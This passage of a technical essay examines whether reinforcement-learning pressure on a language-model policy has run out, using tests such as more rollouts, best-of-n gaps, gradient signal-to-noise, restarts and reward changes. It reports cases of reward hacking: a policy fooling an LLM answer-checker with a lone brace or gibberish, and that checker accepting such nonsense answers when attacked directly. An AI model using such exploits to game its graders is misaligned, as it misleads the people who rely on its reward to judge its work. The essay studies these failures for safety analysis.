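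The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) includes a more technical objection from the writer Gwern. In the example, there are two levers and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left if the rewards swap after training ends. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can instead be trained on a task where the rewards sometimes swap and it can see its past rewards. When the rewards swap after its training has ended and its weights are frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches. A model-free algorithm has therefore produced a policy that adapts to reward by itself, even though training pressure on the network is by definition zero.

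According to another answer in the same discussion, people can add optimization from outside by sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. If that score is uncapped, increasing $n$ selects more extreme responses even from a policy that no longer changes.

To test these possibilities, we could freeze the policy and then swap the payoffs, as in the lever example, or allow more attempts, more reasoning or better tools, and see whether the outcomes become more extreme. Swapping the payoffs detects only policies that respond to reward feedback, and a policy that plans toward a fixed goal may ignore the feedback and still pursue extreme solutions.

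### Tests of training pressure

Several tests can show that training pressure remains. Each has blind spots, so a negative result is much less informative than a positive one.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it can miss | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more rollouts per prompt | Rare failures or rare better responses still exist | Anything too rare for the larger sample | Published, including on a plateaued model |
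| Best of $n$ rollouts | The policy sometimes scores above its own average | Strategies it never samples | Published, mostly to measure range |
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | The current updates share a direction | Gains that come after a stretch of tiny gradients | Published, mostly to choose prompts |
| Restart with new settings or prompts | The old setup contributed to the plateau | Gains that need some other change | Published on plateaued models |
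| Finer or higher-ceiling reward | The policy can still improve in ways the old reward ignored | Whether the old reward still pushes | Published on saturated prompts |
| Freshly trained opponent | The policy has a weakness | Weaknesses this opponent doesn't find | Published for Go |
| Fork with shuffled rewards | The reward is still moving the policy | Rare events that a short fork doesn't include | Proposal for plateaued language models |

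### Many more rollouts

Eight successes in a row are weak evidence that a policy always succeeds. If the failure rate is $q$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For eight rollouts, the bound on the failure rate is about 31%. It drops to 0.6% for 512 rollouts, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. Pooling rollouts from many prompts gives a much tighter bound on the average failure rate, but a single prompt could still fail much more often.

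The same arithmetic applies to prompts the policy never solves. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every time on about 34% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model on 25.8%. Zero successes in 50 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of almost 6%.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had plateaued, the same one that Zeng, Ivison and colleagues trained on new environments. One branch kept 16 rollouts per prompt, and the other increased the number to 512.

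| Rollouts per prompt | Additional hours of training | Mathematics | Code | Logic and puzzle tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 rollouts, most of the small gain came early and part of it was later lost, while with 512 all three scores kept rising. Liu, Lu and colleagues conclude that such plateaus result from too little exploration, not fundamental limits.

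The experiment is good evidence that the model could still improve, but weaker evidence that exploration was the reason, because several other things changed too. The larger batches came with a learning rate about 2.8 times as high, according to the paper's scaling rule. Generation was also faster and fewer groups were tied, so by my calculation the branch with 512 rollouts had trained on about twice as many usable rollouts after 123 hours as the other branch had after 134. The 512-rollout branch's advantage over more than 10,000 individual test results was 0.33 percentage points. This difference is statistically clear for these two checkpoints, but the test can't show how much a second pair of runs would differ.

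A few benchmarks didn't improve consistently in either branch, and Liu, Lu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may not have been enough for the hardest problems. That could be true, but someone could say the same after any negative result.

The number of rollouts per prompt can matter a lot. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model with different numbers, from 8 to 128. On one task, the score was 0.17 with 8 rollouts, 0.18 with 16, 0.31 with 32, 0.65 with 64, and 0.55 with 128. Someone who had tried only 8 and 16 would have concluded that more rollouts didn't help.

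A larger sample is also more likely to include rare successes. A strategy that the policy uses once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 rollouts and a 40% chance of appearing in 512. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) describes such correct but unsampled responses as the core bottleneck of RLVR. More training can make the problem worse. In *BroRL*'s single-update analysis, reinforcing the successes in a sample can take probability away from correct responses that the sample missed.

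### The best of several attempts

Another test compares the policy's average reward with the best of $n$ rollouts:

$$G_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big] - \mathbb{E}[r].$$

In the cauldron example with $n = 16$, the test distinguishes the capped reward from the uncapped one well. With the capped reward, the gap is 0.04 at a mean of 10 buckets and less than 0.001 at a mean of 12. With the uncapped reward, it is about 0.18 whether the mean is 10 or 8,000.

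With rewards of 0 and 1, $G_n$ is the difference between pass@$n$ and pass@1. Researchers such as Yue and colleagues have often measured both, but to study the range of problems a model can solve. A positive gap shows that the policy already produces some responses that are better than its average, so training has something to reinforce.

Luck can also create a gap between the best reward and the average. If every reward is a coin flip between 0 and 1, the best of 16 is almost always 1 and the average is one half, although there is nothing to learn. Scoring the chosen responses a second time would expose the luck, because their average would fall back to one half. In card games the luck is in the deal, so the second score has to come from new deals.

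A shrinking gap between pass@256 and pass@1 is ambiguous, because a policy can score better on this test of exhaustion by losing its rare solutions. In the run of 20 passes described earlier, the gap narrowed by five points, almost entirely because pass@256 fell.

### The gradient's signal and noise

A third approach is to look at the gradient itself. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient estimated from one batch. Its *signal-to-noise ratio* is

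$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2},$$

the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance around it. For a single prompt with success rate $p$ and $N \geq 3$ rollouts, Zhang and colleagues prove that the ratio is below $4Np(1-p)$ whenever $p$ is under 1/4 or over 3/4. With eight rollouts and a 99% success rate, the bound is 0.32. In the two-response example, the actual ratio is about 0.08, so the variance is twelve times as large as the squared signal. (The preprint carries a notice about an unspecified issue under investigation, but the two-response calculation agrees with the bound.)

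I think Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that noise dominates at such extremes and makes additional sampling meaningless. Averaging more batches reduces the noise, and at a ratio of 0.08, about 50 batches would make the signal twice as large as its standard error. Their guarantee of improvement fails when the ratio is below 1, but it assumes a fixed step size. With small enough steps, the expected reward still rises. Learning at a low ratio is slow and takes a lot of sampling, but this doesn't show that the pressure toward extreme solutions has stopped.

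A low ratio doesn't show that the policy is good, either. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) calculated the inverse ratio for several control problems and found that it typically rose as the policy approached an optimum. In some cases it grew without limit, which can destabilize training. But Zhang and colleagues' bound is the same at a 1% success rate as at 99%.

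*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) shows that the gradient can be tiny while nearly all the reward is still left to gain. The policy chose among three actions, only one of which earned a reward. When it started out nearly certain of a wrong action, the gradient was tiny, and none of the tested methods moved the policy away from that action within 1,000 steps. After the researchers added noise to the rewards, their alternative estimator let the policy drift far enough to learn the right action.

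We could measure the signal by splitting the rollouts into two independent halves, computing a gradient from each, and taking their inner product. On average, this equals the squared length of the true gradient, because the noise in the two halves is unrelated. I don't know of anyone who has used this to decide whether a language model's plateau was final. The inner product would describe only the current policy, and a large gain can follow a long stretch of tiny gradients.

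### Restarting with something changed

Restarts have produced the clearest positive results so far. The resumed runs described above made more progress after restarting with a constant learning rate, with newly generated problems, or from an earlier checkpoint with a higher entropy coefficient. A positive result shows that the policy could still improve under the new settings, but not that it would have improved under the old ones.

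A negative result depends heavily on which change someone tries. *Save Your Saturated Data* gives an idea of how much, since it tested several changes on saturated problems in addition to the deliberate failures described earlier. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

| Change to the training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
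| Rephrased problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Irrelevant text added to the problems | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Added reward for a reward model's score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Added reward for the quality of the reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Added reward for unusual approaches | 27.97 | 35.11 |

Of these six changes, only the reward model's score helped both models. A higher temperature, probably the first thing most people would try, helped one and hurt the other. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Deliberately generated failures worked better than any of the six changes on both models. Someone who had tried only rephrasing and temperature on the larger model could easily have concluded that nothing more could be gained from the data.

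Combining checkpoints can produce a better policy without further training. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined the weight changes of two checkpoints from the same run. The result scored 54.17% on AIME 2024, while the best of 19 measured checkpoints scored 50.83%. That is a difference of only four responses out of 120 (30 problems with four responses each). The average over nine benchmarks is better evidence, and it rose by 2.1 points over the stronger of the two checkpoints. So the best checkpoint of a run isn't necessarily the best policy available. This result doesn't show whether training exerts any pressure toward the better policy.

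### Changing the reward or the opponent

A finer reward can distinguish between responses that used to tie, and a higher ceiling rewards going beyond the old maximum. For the policy that averages 14 buckets, raising the cap to 20 makes the reward $\min(x,20)/20$ and increases the gradient from 0.000003 to 0.05. This shows that the policy could still change a lot, but the new reward created that pressure, and almost none remained under the old one.

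The new pressure may also lead to a worse result. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared several ways of checking its answers. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format, so the researchers had a small language model review the answers the rules rejected. Average test accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

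They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better. It improved on a fixed set of examples but did worse as a reward. After about 450 iterations, the training reward surged, but scores from GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, did not show a similar improvement. The policy had learned to get past the checker with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish. By the end, the reward according to GPT-4o had dropped steeply. This is close to a textbook case of edge instantiation, and the training reward alone would have suggested that the policy was improving.

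The training reward is worth comparing with an independent judge throughout a run, especially after a reward changes. The two rewards stayed within 0.004 of each other with a different kind of checker that outputs a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

In games, a newly trained opponent serves a similar purpose. Repeated attacks on KataGo found weaknesses that its self-play curve couldn't have revealed. A successful attack shows that the policy has something to learn against that opponent, though ordinary self-play may put no pressure on it to learn this. The same approach should work for language models. A proposed test for exhausted pressure is to freeze the policy and train a second model to write solvable problems that the policy fails on, with a separate check that each problem has a correct answer.

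### Why no finite test is conclusive

Suppose a policy has produced a million rollouts without ever using some strategy. The 95% upper bound on the strategy's probability is then about three in a million. If the true probability is one in a billion, there was a 99.9% chance of not seeing it. A sufficiently rare strategy can go unseen in any finite number of rollouts.

Probabilities this low can easily arise. If a strategy needs three unusual steps, and the policy takes each one 0.1% of the time, the full sequence occurs about once in a billion attempts. When the individual steps earn nothing, the reward doesn't help the policy learn them one at a time.

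Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy usually assume that the learner keeps trying every action. Turner objects that a real system that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so these theorems have little bearing on the systems people actually train. Without exhaustive exploration, a policy may never find an extreme solution, which is reassuring, but its failure to find one so far doesn't show that none exists.

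In an example from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, a small language model used as a checker without fine-tuning caused no visible trouble during training. When they attacked it directly with 13 types of nonsense answer on 471 problems, it accepted "empty" answers, such as a lone brace, 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time. The model being trained had apparently never used this one-character exploit.

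They suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the exploit. The incentive to use it may also have been weaker than it appears from the numbers. An answer that works a quarter of the time increases expected reward only on problems that the policy solves less than a quarter of the time, though the incentive did exist on those problems.

Attacking the reward directly complements the other tests because it doesn't depend on what the policy happens to sample. But the search is still finite, so testing thirteen types of attack can't rule out that another type would work.

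### A usable standard

Nobody can prove that pressure has ended forever and under all conditions, so it makes more sense to ask for the limited claim in the definition of exhausted pressure: *over a stated horizon and set of interventions, further training brings no meaningful reward-driven change*. Anyone who makes this claim has to specify the horizon, the interventions, and how much change counts as meaningful.

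The horizon should be long compared with the training so far. Near a ceiling, the log-odds of success can grow with the logarithm of training time, so training for another 5% of the run will show almost nothing. Training for ten times the original run would be a much better test, but few people will pay for it. A shorter horizon is fine if the claim is limited to match. The horizon should be measured in rollouts as well as updates, because filtering out tied groups can hide how rare failures have become.

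"Meaningful" needs a numerical threshold. When reward is within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum, it can't rise by more than $\varepsilon$, so a test based on reward alone would pass automatically. The test should therefore also measure whatever might become extreme, such as response length, resource use, unusual actions, or disagreement with an independent judge.

To show that reward drives a change, an experiment should compare against the shuffled-reward fork described earlier. It also has to be sensitive enough. If benchmark averages vary between seeds by 0.4 points, as in the saturated-data experiments, and each branch has three seeds, then a measured difference of zero is consistent with a true difference of up to about 0.9 points in either direction. An experiment of this size would probably miss a half-point change.

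The interventions should match how conditions might change. If a model will train on new problems next month, restarting training on new problems matters most. For a game-playing policy, testing it against a new opponent matters most. If the reward comes from another model, testers should attack that model directly.

In the cauldron example, if a meaningful change is half a bucket and the horizon is another 1,000 units of training time, a policy with a mean of 12 buckets fails the standard. Its mean would rise by about 0.7, even though its reward would improve by less than 0.001. The mean of a policy at 13 buckets would rise by only about 0.1, so the pressure on it counts as exhausted for the reward capped at ten. If the set of interventions includes raising the cap to 20, the same policy fails, because its mean would rise by seven buckets in about 150 units.
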